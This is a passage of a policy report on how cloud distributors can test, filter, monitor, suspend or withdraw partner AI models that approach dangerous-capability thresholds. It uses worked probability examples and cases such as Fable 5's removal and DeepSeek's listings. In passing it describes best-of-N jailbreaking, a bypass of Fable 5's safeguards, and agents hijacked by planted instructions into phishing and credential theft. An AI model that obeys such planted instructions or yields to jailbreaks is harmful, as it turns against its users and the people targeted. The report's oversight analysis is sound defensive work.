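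If a developer will not provide a version of its model without safeguards, a distributor can still ask for the records of the developer's own tests. METR relied mainly on such records when it concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold for automated AI research. According to Krishna and colleagues, Amazon gave METR the RE-Bench transcripts, the scores on standard benchmarks and information that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation. A distributor's specialists could check a partner's transcripts to see whether the model refused, whether it had suitable tools and whether the testers gave up too soon, but they could not check what the developer left out.

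## What a distributor can withhold, restrict or monitor

A distributor that can't fully test a partner model still controls how its own platform offers it. The distributor can take seven main measures, from not listing the model to removing it after launch. The table shows who can use each measure and which threshold risk it reduces most. The last column is an interpretation, because companies rarely tie these measures to particular thresholds.

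| Measure | Who can use it | Threshold risk it reduces most |
|---|---|---|
| Not listing the model | The distributor, or the developer by not supplying it | Misuse of every kind through that platform, and theft of any copy the distributor would have stored |
| Limited preview | Either company | Cyberattacks and weapons work by unknown customers |
| Approval of individual customers | The distributor, though the developer may reserve some decisions | Misuse by customers who want safeguards switched off |
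| Default filters | The distributor for the platform's filters, the developer for its own | Single requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Misuse detection | Whichever company runs the service | Cyberattacks and weapons planning spread over many requests |
| Suspension of a customer | The distributor, and sometimes the developer | Repeated misuse by one customer |
| Removal of the model | The distributor, the developer or a government | Dangers that come to light after launch |

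### Choosing the models and the customers

A distributor chooses its catalogue, so it can decline to list a model unless a contract requires the listing. Declining prevents all misuse of the model through that platform but does little about automated AI research, because the developer's own staff can use the model whether or not anyone sells it.

The hyperscalers list the strongest partner models very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and AWS offered it on Bedrock the same day, as did Google, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gerstenhaber (2026) presented the launch in *Claude Fable 5* as proof of Google's commitment to bringing the newest models straight to its platform. A distributor that launches a model on its release day must check it beforehand, if the developer gives it early access, or while customers are already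 using it.

A limited preview falls between withholding a model and releasing it to all customers. Microsoft chose one for Grok 4 in 2025 after its red team's findings, but the main previews of 2026 were the developer's idea. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the limits on cybersecurity and biology. AWS offered it on Bedrock only as a limited preview, for a small group of vetted customers. AWS (2026) describes the same arrangement for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1. The preview reduces cyber and biological risk by keeping the less protected version from unvetted customers.

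Anthropic and the US government decided who could have the earlier Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved, and later added about 50 more. Anthropic also cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request.

AWS also controlled how quickly customers got Fable 5, opening access account by account based partly on how much each customer used Bedrock. This looks like a way to ration computing capacity, but a distributor could also use it to keep a risky model from new or unfamiliar accounts.

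Microsoft's approval system mainly limits who can turn off a model's safeguards. Microsoft says every Azure customer can use the models it sells directly, except those it classes as "Limited Access Services", for which it sets eligibility rules. Customers can adjust how strict the content filters are, but they need approval to turn any of them off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft also says the criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models, which it doesn't name.

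On Bedrock, the developer has more say over exemptions. Some customers want "zero data retention", meaning nobody stores their prompts or the model's replies. AWS considers these requests model by model with the developer, and for Claude it sends customers to Anthropic, which manages eligibility. Anthropic can therefore influence which customers Amazon monitors on Amazon's own service.

Approving an account is also different from approving the people who use it. A cloud company knows which business pays the bill, but that business may have thousands of employees or build the model into a product for the public. Black Forest Labs tries to deal with this through its Azure terms, which Microsoft publishes. They require customers who build products on its models to filter or review the output, monitor for abuse, and cut off any user who breaks the rules.

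### Filters on each request

A distributor can put a filter on any model it runs, even one it can't retrain, because the filter only checks the model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's default filters target ordinary abuse, so they do little about the risks that threshold frameworks address.

Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5, supplied the filters most relevant to those risks. They are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies. When they flag a prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happens automatically for customers on Bedrock, who pay Opus prices for the answer.

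According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than earlier models, so it also turned away more legitimate work. For example, security staff looking for flaws in their own software ask many of the same questions as attackers.

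Amazon could add its own filter to Claude, like the ones it strengthened for Nova 2.0 Lite. A separately built filter might catch requests that Anthropic's missed, though it would probably also block additional legitimate ones.

OpenAI likewise set the limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in September 2026 for its own API, Azure and Bedrock. Two days before the rollout began, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to expand less restricted access through its own Daybreak programme. OpenAI's threshold therefore led to a restriction that also applied to customers on other companies' clouds, as it should under the developer-only view. A distributor could go further by limiting the model to approved accounts.

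### Watching for misuse over time

A filter that judges each request separately can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each request in an espionage or data-extortion campaign may also look harmless on its own. To find such patterns, a company has to store the traffic for a while and examine the requests together.

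In April 2026, AWS still described Bedrock's misuse detection as fully automatic, with no human review of prompts or replies. AWS changed its service terms on 1 June, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The new wording let AWS store traffic for up to 30 days to look for violations. Fable 5 arrived eight days later, and Anthropic required 30-day storage and human review for it.

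Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same kind of data retention requirement. Anthropic has designated it a "Covered Model", its category for models at the capability level of Mythos or similar. The requirement applies wherever customers get the model. On Google Cloud, the stored data stays with Google. On Microsoft Foundry, customers who normally have zero data retention must set up a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model.

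On Bedrock, AWS itself stores and reviews traffic, and it blocks any customer who has not agreed to this. AWS's pages differ slightly on what its staff may read. The data retention page allows review of any request to Fable 5.1, while the abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

Anthropic set the restriction, and Amazon enforces it. AWS reads customers' content for this purpose only when a model's developer requires human review. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement, and AWS stores none of its traffic, even if a customer chooses a setting that allows storage.

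Under this division of work, AWS may monitor a model less closely than it monitors Claude if the model's developer has no threshold framework, because such a developer is less likely to demand careful monitoring. A distributor could avoid this by setting a minimum level of monitoring for every powerful partner model, regardless of what its developer asks for.

AWS stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but this rule does not apply to four gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights. The exception makes sense because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could run those models privately. The rule covers every other OpenAI model on Bedrock, which would include Astra. AWS doesn't explain whether it or OpenAI wanted the rule. Terms differ between developers, which suggests but doesn't confirm that each negotiated its own.

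Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme AWS built with Anthropic, have zero data retention for the Fable models until 31 December 2026. Until then, AWS has no stored prompts from these customers to search for patterns, though the filters on individual requests can still work. After that date, AWS will store their traffic for up to 30 days, but it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and keep the data in their own storage.

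Customers had pressed for something like this. InfoQ quoted a German user who called the June rules a "deal breaker", and another who could not legally share health data with Anthropic without a new contract. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's value lay in its neutrality between customers and developers. People with legal duties to protect data have reasonable grounds for these objections, and a distributor might therefore hesitate to monitor more than its partners require.

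Keeping each cloud's data separate also makes it harder to find patterns across requests. Anthropic wanted to store traffic so that it could compare many requests. Someone could now send some through Bedrock, some through Google Cloud and the rest directly to Anthropic, leaving each company with only part of the evidence. The companies could warn each other about suspicious accounts without sharing prompts, but customers would want to know what the warnings contained.

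### Suspending a customer

AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to Bedrock as a whole. According to ConductAtlas' *Third-Party Model Provider Policy Incorporation by Reference*, AWS's terms make each developer's usage policy part of the customer's contract with AWS. AWS can therefore act on a breach of Anthropic's policy even if AWS has no equivalent rule.

On Azure, the terms that customers must follow vary by developer. Black Forest Labs' terms end a customer's licence automatically if the customer breaks them. Meta's terms forbid using its Llama models for work on biological or chemical weapons, and Meta can enforce that ban directly. Both the developer and Microsoft can therefore act against a customer, but Microsoft is more likely to notice a breach because it runs the service.

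Suspending an account works best against slow or repeated misuse. It could interrupt a group that spends weeks using a model to break into companies. It is much weaker against somebody who needs one good answer about a pathogen, because that person may have it before anyone reviews the account. A suspended customer can also try another cloud provider or open a new account under another name.

### The removal of Fable 5

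Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off every platform, and Anthropic did so. A distributor's research had led to the order.

Amazon researchers testing the newly released Fable 5 found a way round its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. In their account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June on a call with White House officials about another matter, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. Both versions rely on unnamed sources. Amazon said publicly only that governments often ask large cloud companies about security risks.

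The next day, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received the export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered some of the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from all users by about 10 p.m.

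AWS (2026) told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in order to comply with the directive. Other models that Amazon offered, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government ordered a restriction on some users, the developer extended it to all of them, and the distributor applied it to its own customers.

AWS did not mention its colleagues' research in that notice, or any restriction of its own before Anthropic's request. InfoQ reported that the models had been available for three days, which matches the time between launch and the directive. Amazon apparently kept selling the model even though it had evidence it thought serious enough to discuss with the government. It may have lacked the contractual right to withdraw the model alone, and it may also have judged that removing Fable 5 from Bedrock would achieve little while Google, Microsoft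 and Anthropic still sold it.

The distributors did not control the model's return either. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, promising to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

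Removal works for a closed model that companies run on their own servers. The shutdown came less than five hours after the directive. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that way.

### What lies beyond a distributor's control

Amazon could find the weakness in Fable 5, report it, add a filter or stop selling the model, but only Anthropic could retrain the model to refuse the request. If a developer will not fix a problem, a distributor can add filters or withdraw the model. A distributor could also retrain its own copy of an open-weight model, but attackers could still download the original.

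A distributor also can't monitor traffic it never receives, such as prompts to the Claude models that Anthropic runs for Microsoft's customers. For some sensitive work, even Anthropic doesn't keep the prompts after answering, according to Virtualization Review. So Microsoft has little ability to investigate misuse of Claude, even though it knows who the customer is.

The hardest problem with withholding a model is that customers can go elsewhere. The Fable case shows that how much this matters depends on which capability is considered dangerous. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small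 Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, an attacker could easily replace what was lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. An administration official disagreed about what mattered, telling Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

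Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while the official judged it by what the underlying model could do. Other models were good substitutes if the safeguards reliably confined users to routine work, but not if a better bypass could reach the rest of the model's abilities. Anthropic itself thinks that no safeguard is perfect and that someone will probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, so the official's concern had some basis. But Amazon's finding was weak evidence that someone had already found one.

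A distributor that decides alone not to offer a middling model accomplishes little, because many other models are as good. If only one developer's models have a dangerous capability, refusing to offer them removes one of the few ways to get it, though users can usually still go to the developer or a rival cloud.

Amazon's warning had a much larger effect than any refusal could have had, because it led to the model's removal from every channel at once. Warnings like this have serious drawbacks as a general method, since the government gave Anthropic little explanation and 90 minutes' notice to take the models down. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

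### What refusal still removes

Even when a model is available elsewhere, a hyperscaler's refusal takes away some things that are hard to replace.

A distributor can withhold easy access to computing at scale. An open-weight model is free to download, but running thousands of copies takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and a hosted service provides both. Withholding that service matters more for cyberattacks, where an attacker may want to probe many targets at once, than for a biological weapon, where a short conversation might supply the missing step. It helps less if the same hyperscaler will rent the attacker bare servers on which to run the model.

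A distributor can also withhold integration with a customer's existing systems. Microsoft launched Fable 5 in Foundry as a model for agents in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and in its Foundry Agent Service. These agents can work on a company's code and use its tools. Keeping a model out of these agents reduces the damage it could do by mistake or by pursuing a goal nobody intended, and limits what an intruder could do after breaking into the company's account.

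Refusing to carry a model also removes a route through corporate purchasing. Before Fable 5, according to InfoQ, Bedrock passed legal reviews and security questionnaires because it promised to keep data inside AWS. A hospital that has the necessary health-data agreement with Amazon can't switch to another supplier the same day. But hospitals are unlikely to build weapons, and attackers don't need legal approval to use another supplier. Refusal therefore reduces accidents and large-scale dependence on a model more than it hinders a determined criminal.

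A listing on Azure or Bedrock is also a kind of endorsement, because buyers may assume that a large cloud company has looked at the model and found it acceptable. If a distributor refuses to list a model and publishes its reasons, other platforms and customers can ask the developer about them. If it doesn't explain its refusal, they may conclude only that the two companies couldn't agree on a price.

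### Which threshold promises a distributor could keep

The easiest promise in a threshold framework for a distributor to adopt is to have safeguards in place before deployment, because the distributor can supply filters and misuse detection and test them on its own service. Amazon could also set the conditions for listing a model that the role-based view suggests. If its contract with the developer allowed it, Amazon could promise to withdraw a model when the developer didn't fix a serious weakness within a stated time.

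A distributor would need to limit its safety promises to its own platform. Amazon can keep an unsafe version of Claude off Bedrock, but it can't guarantee that the world will be safe from that version. Microsoft would also have to settle in its contracts who supplies the safeguards when the developer runs the model, as Anthropic does for Claude in Foundry. If Microsoft can't verify those safeguards, it could still refuse to sell access.

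A distributor can change its own catalogue, but that can't stop a developer's training or restrict the developer's own staff.

A hyperscaler that rents computing power to the developer can also cut off that supply. Microsoft and Amazon have each supplied computing power to a leading developer. But the hyperscaler would be interrupting training as a computing supplier, under a separate contract, and the developer may have other suppliers. Distribution agreements do not give a company this power, so a distributor that copied a developer's promise to pause training would be promising something it could not do.

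## When a distributor's test adds to the developer's

A distributor's test of a partner model is useful mainly when it catches something the developer missed. How often that happens depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong and how much the second test differs from the first. A simple calculation shows how these factors interact, using invented numbers because real error rates for threshold tests are unknown.

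### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer reports that its model is below a biological-weapons threshold, and there is a 5% chance that the report is wrong. The distributor then runs its own test, which catches half of the models that the developer wrongly cleared and wrongly flags 5% of the models that are below the threshold.

Suppose the developer has cleared 2,000 such models, 100 of them wrongly. The distributor's test flags 50 of those 100, along with 95 of the 1,900 that were correctly cleared, so only about a third of the 145 flags are right. Of the 1,855 models the test doesn't flag, 50 are over the threshold. A model that isn't flagged therefore has about a 2.7% chance of being over, down from 5% before the test.

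The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold before the distributor tests it. Let d be the share of over-threshold models that the distributor's test catches, counting only those the developer missed, and let f be the rate of false alarms. Then:

- Chance that the model is over the threshold after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
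- Share of alarms that are right = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

If the test catches only a tenth of the developer's errors, d falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The distributor then learns very little from the test, because a clean result leaves the chance that the developer was wrong at about 4.7%, and only about one alarm in ten is correct.

Even in the better case, about two in three alarms are false. But an alarm still raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 34%, which is too high to ignore when the danger is a biological weapon. The sensible response is one the distributor can reverse, such as delaying the launch while it checks the result with the developer, rather than refusing the model permanently.

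### Why overlap matters more than accuracy

The catch rate in the formula differs from the test's overall accuracy. If two equally accurate tests miss the same models, running both is hardly better than running one.

Of 100 models over the threshold, the developer's test would catch 80 and miss 20. The distributor's test would also catch 80. The table keeps the 5% starting chance and the 5% false alarm rate, and shows three ways the two sets of 80 could overlap.

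| How far the two tests share errors | Caught by both | Missed by the developer, caught by the distributor | Chance of being over after a clean result | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64 | 16 of 20 | 1.1% | 46% |
| Partly | 70 | 10 of 20 | 2.7% | 34% |
| Mostly | 78 | 2 of 20 | 4.7% | 10% |

A distributor's test repeats the developer's errors when it uses the same methods. If both companies use the same public benchmark, the second score will repeat the first. If both test a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, both will underestimate what the model can do. They may also hire the same small group of specialists, or overlook the same way of building a weapon. The distributor's test adds more if it uses private questions, different experts and a different approach to elicitation, even if it is somewhat less accurate overall.

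Some benchmarks would add little in any case. For the screening step in its framework, Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that most strong models pass doesn't distinguish between them. The biology section of WMDP would not qualify, since the four models compared earlier all scored above 80% on it. A distributor that repeated it on a partner's model would almost certainly reach the same conclusion as the developer.

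Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which is a real case of low overlap between a distributor's tests and the developer's. They were testing the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability, so this was not a threshold test. The dispute that followed showed that a second team can find something the first team missed and the two can still disagree about whether it matters.

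### Models that nobody has tested

The same test is much more informative when no one has tested the model before. Suppose an untested model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, so 400 of 2,000 such models are over it. The distributor's test flags 200 of those 400 and raises 80 false alarms, so about 71% of the models it flags are over the threshold. If the test doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 20% to about 12%.

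The starting figures of 20% and 5% could describe the same model before and after a clean result on a developer's test that catches 80% of dangerous models and has a 5% false alarm rate. A clean result on the distributor's weaker test lowers the estimated risk by about eight percentage points when that test comes first, but by only about two when it follows a good test by the developer. The distributor's test alone leaves a 12% risk, more than twice the 5% left after the developer's, so a modest test by a distributor is a poor replacement for a careful one by the developer.

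Some developers have a framework but may not follow it. If a distributor thinks it equally likely that the developer tested properly and that it did not test at all, the starting chance is 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%. A clean result from the distributor's test lowers that to about 7%, and about 59% of alarms are right. xAI's Grok 4 was close to this situation for the six weeks between its release and its model card, when a distributor had xAI's Seoul promise but no results. A published framework justifies starting from 5% only if the distributor can see that the developer has applied it.

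Untested models are not all equally likely to be dangerous, so a distributor should not assume a 20% chance for each. Microsoft's catalogue already held more than 1,800 models in early 2025, most of them small or specialised. Even if none of them exceeded the threshold, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 90. A distributor therefore needs a quick check of general ability to choose which models to test further. The models most worth testing are capable ones from developers that publish no evidence about dangerous abilities.

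### DeepSeek on the clouds

The Chinese company DeepSeek makes models that are among the strongest whose weights anyone can download, but it is not one of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks on METR's December 2025 list. DeepSeek may test for dangerous capabilities privately, but a distributor can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

The hyperscalers quickly added DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released R1, its first widely used reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, according to BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek R1 models now available on AWS*. Microsoft offered it nine days later (BGR, 2025), and AWS followed the next day. Thousands of AWS customers had already deployed R1 by March, when AWS began to run it for them as a managed service, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*.

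DeepSeek's V4 models arrived just as fast. Microsoft's catalogue dates its version of V4 Pro to 23 April 2026. A week later, Microsoft employee RashaudSavage (2026) announced in *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* that the smaller V4 Flash was available and that Pro would follow soon. Google added V4.1-Flash as a preview on 14 October, according to Google Cloud. Amazon may have been slower with this generation, since the *DeepSeek* page in AWS's European documentation lists R1, V3.1 and V3.2 but no V4 model.

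The companies described less testing as time went on.

| Model | Distributor and date | Safety testing described at launch |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Microsoft, January 2025 | Red teaming, automated assessments and security reviews, with no results |
| V3.1 | AWS, later in 2025 | None by AWS; customers should check for bias and monitor the results |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Microsoft, December 2025 | None |
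| V4 Flash | Microsoft, April 2026 | None; customers can evaluate the model with their own data |

For R1, Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* claimed "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" but gave no methods. Nine days is long enough to run benchmarks and try to bypass a model's refusals, but hardly long enough to recruit hundreds of people for an uplift study. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* left the checking to customers. *Introducing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in Microsoft Foundry* (RashaudSavage, 2025) promoted Azure's security and monitoring tools without mentioning any test of the models. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the entry for the larger V4 model, calls it "secure and managed by Microsoft", but in a passage about billing, support and infrastructure.

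These are marketing pages, so someone may have run a test that they don't mention. But a customer or regulator couldn't learn from them whether a hyperscaler had checked if V4 would help with weapons.

Platform safeguards also varied. When R1 first reached Amazon's marketplace, customers could apply AWS's content filters to it only through a separate programming interface, according to an AWS post that The Stack quoted. Customers who did not connect the filters were presumably using the model without them.

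DeepSeek is one of several such developers. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced models from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. None of the five was on METR's list two months earlier, although Zhipu had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and MiniMax had made the same promise in February 2025.

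### What outside testers found

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 reached Azure and Bedrock. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

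A distributor would want to know both results before launch, and it could have run both tests itself. But the results are little help in judging whether a model crosses a capability threshold. A model that answers every dangerous question is a serious risk only if its answers are good, and CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek one. The comparison also wasn't politically neutral. President Trump's AI plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, the jailbreak gap is so wide that a slanted choice of tests probably doesn't explain all of it.

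CAISI's report on V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, shows more directly what a second test can add. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's own test suite put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language.

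CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check its setup. It learned nothing new about the model from this, because the two tests overlapped completely. It did learn something new from questions that DeepSeek had not used and could not have trained on. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look weak.

DeepSeek erred in the harmless direction here by making its model look more capable than it was. Companies have a reason to overstate general ability because they advertise it. They have the opposite incentive with dangerous abilities, so a second tester would be looking for understatement. CAISI's suite included cyber tasks but no test of help with biological weapons, so the report does not show whether V4 Pro is near a CBRN threshold.

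Britain's AISI found a smaller gap on cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

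The lag was longer when the models had to carry out a whole attack. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, since it has fewer of these tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them.

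V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but this was hardly an obstacle because the testers asked again. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus and about $1.19 with V4 Pro.

These findings affect the starting chance in the worked example. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, they would match the hacking skill of the best closed models of April 2026 between August and November of that year. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, because the April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI supports that caution. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's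 safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

A distributor can no longer assume that open-weight models are too far behind closed models to reach cyber thresholds. It could use the lag between them to decide when to test. Once a closed model has reached a developer's threshold, any open model released four months or more afterwards deserves a serious test before a hyperscaler offers it. Google listed GLM-5.2 on 24 August, weeks after AISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested. Google's short release note mentions coding and long tasks but no safety test.

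The weights are already public by then, so the test can determine only whether the hyperscaler offers the model at scale and with how much monitoring.

### Money, speed and rivalry

A second test also has to be independent of the developer, but the hyperscalers have financial ties to the companies whose models they would judge. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. All three also sell access to Claude, so each would lose sales if a test result delayed a new Claude model.

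The worked example shows how such ties could matter even if nobody falsified anything. Many results in a threshold test depend on judgment, as when Amazon decided that a "meaningful" gain in planning a radiological attack fell short of its threshold. A tester that gives its partner the benefit of the doubt will miss more of the developer's errors. If this leniency cut the share of errors caught from half to a tenth, the distributor's clean result would add almost nothing to the developer's, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

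The hyperscalers also compete with the developers, which gives them the opposite incentive. Within three days in August 2026, Amazon expanded its offering of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026) and announced Grok 4.6 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). Both compete with Amazon's Nova. Google made its own Gemini 4 Argon generally available one day before it listed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. A company that wanted to protect its own model could be too ready to judge a rival's model dangerous. If that bias raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 20%, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

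The hyperscalers' actions so far suggest that their wish to sell every popular model is stronger than either bias. Microsoft listed R1 while it was a major investor in OpenAI, which was then accusing DeepSeek of using its data without permission. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 to the White House despite its investment in Anthropic. Neither case involved a threshold test, and two cases are limited evidence, but they count against the idea that distributors would simply protect the companies they invest in.

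Competition to list models first is a more consistent pressure. When R1 arrived, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the company had always focused on making popular models easy to start using "right away", according to CRN's *AWS Adds DeepSeek’s R1 AI Model To Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker*. AWS then advertised that it was the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a fully managed service. Customers respond to speed, and deployments of R1-0528 on Microsoft's platform grew to four times those of the original R1 in under 36 hours, according to Moneypenny (2025), *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*.

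A team with only a week to test a model will use public benchmarks and standard jailbreaks, which the developer has most likely already run. Private questions and different experts reduce this overlap, but writing the questions and recruiting the experts takes longer. A hyperscaler that tests only as long as its rivals' launch dates allow will therefore tend to run the tests that add least to the developer's.

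### The gatekeeper objection

Even if the hyperscalers did all this well, one could object that three companies would decide which AI models most businesses can easily use. No voter or court gave them that role, and a rejected developer might have no right of appeal. Small and foreign developers would suffer most because they depend on the large platforms to reach corporate customers. A cloud company could also drop a Chinese model to please the government and give safety as the reason.

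Honest errors would add to the problem. If each of the three ran a separate test with a 5% false alarm rate, and their errors were independent, a model below the threshold would have about a 14% chance of failing at least one.

Refusing to distribute a model does little for safety if customers can easily get it from another cloud or the developer's website. Defenders of distributor testing would therefore weaken their own case by citing those alternatives to play down the distributor's power. When customers can't easily switch, the refusal is a real exercise of private power. For most businesses, a hyperscaler's refusal probably falls between these two cases, so how the hyperscaler decides matters.

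The hyperscalers could limit this power by jointly paying for a single evaluation of each powerful model and all using the result, much as AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3. Sharing would cut costs and false alarms, and no single rival would control the outcome, but it would also give up some protection. In the worked example, one shared test leaves a 2.7% chance that a cleared model is over the threshold. Three unrelated tests, each catching half of the developer's errors, would leave about 0.8%. In practice the three would probably use similar methods, so the loss from sharing would be smaller than that. Each company would still need to decide for itself what to sell, since rivals who agreed to refuse a competitor's product could face antitrust complaints.

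A distributor could also leave the testing to outsiders. For Microsoft's own models, internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside testers, who may test the model themselves or review Microsoft's tests. The same rule would suit a partner's model, though the experts would also need to be independent of the sales staff. Governments have also begun to test models as buyers. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when federal bodies buy AI.

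Outside testing can be quick. CAISI published its results on V4 Pro eight days after the date of Microsoft's catalogue version, so a hyperscaler that waited for them would have listed the model about a week later. Microsoft's catalogue entry still repeats DeepSeek's claim that the model "significantly bridges the gap" with leading closed models, and it doesn't mention CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag. However, CAISI tests only some models, and it is part of a government with its own views on Chinese AI, so a hyperscaler that relied on CAISI alone would be replacing commercial bias with political bias.

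Published criteria would help against both. Before testing anything, a hyperscaler could announce which models it will test, what result would lead it to refuse to distribute a model, and how a developer can challenge the result. It could then apply the same rules to the developers it invests in, the ones it competes with and the ones its government dislikes. Outsiders could compare its decisions with the rules without seeing the test questions, which would have to stay secret. The first real check on this promise would come when a strong model from a company the hyperscaler partly owns triggered an alarm that had a one-in-three chance of being right.

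## What a framework written for a distributor would contain

None of the three hyperscalers appears to have published a framework for the models it sells on behalf of other companies. A distributor could write one by adapting developers' existing clauses to suit a company that did not train the model.

The clauses a distributor can carry out are also the most common. METR found deployment safeguards and accountability rules in all twelve published frameworks, and protection of model weights in eleven. Only eight include conditions for halting development, which a distributor could not promise for a partner's model. A distributor could borrow wording from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain template of example clauses and blanks.

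### The clauses

The left column of the table summarizes existing developer frameworks, mostly Microsoft's. The middle column is a synthesis that no company has adopted. The right column shows which parts already exist as published proposals or practice.

| In a developer's framework | What a distributor could promise | Does anyone already do it? |
|---|---|---|
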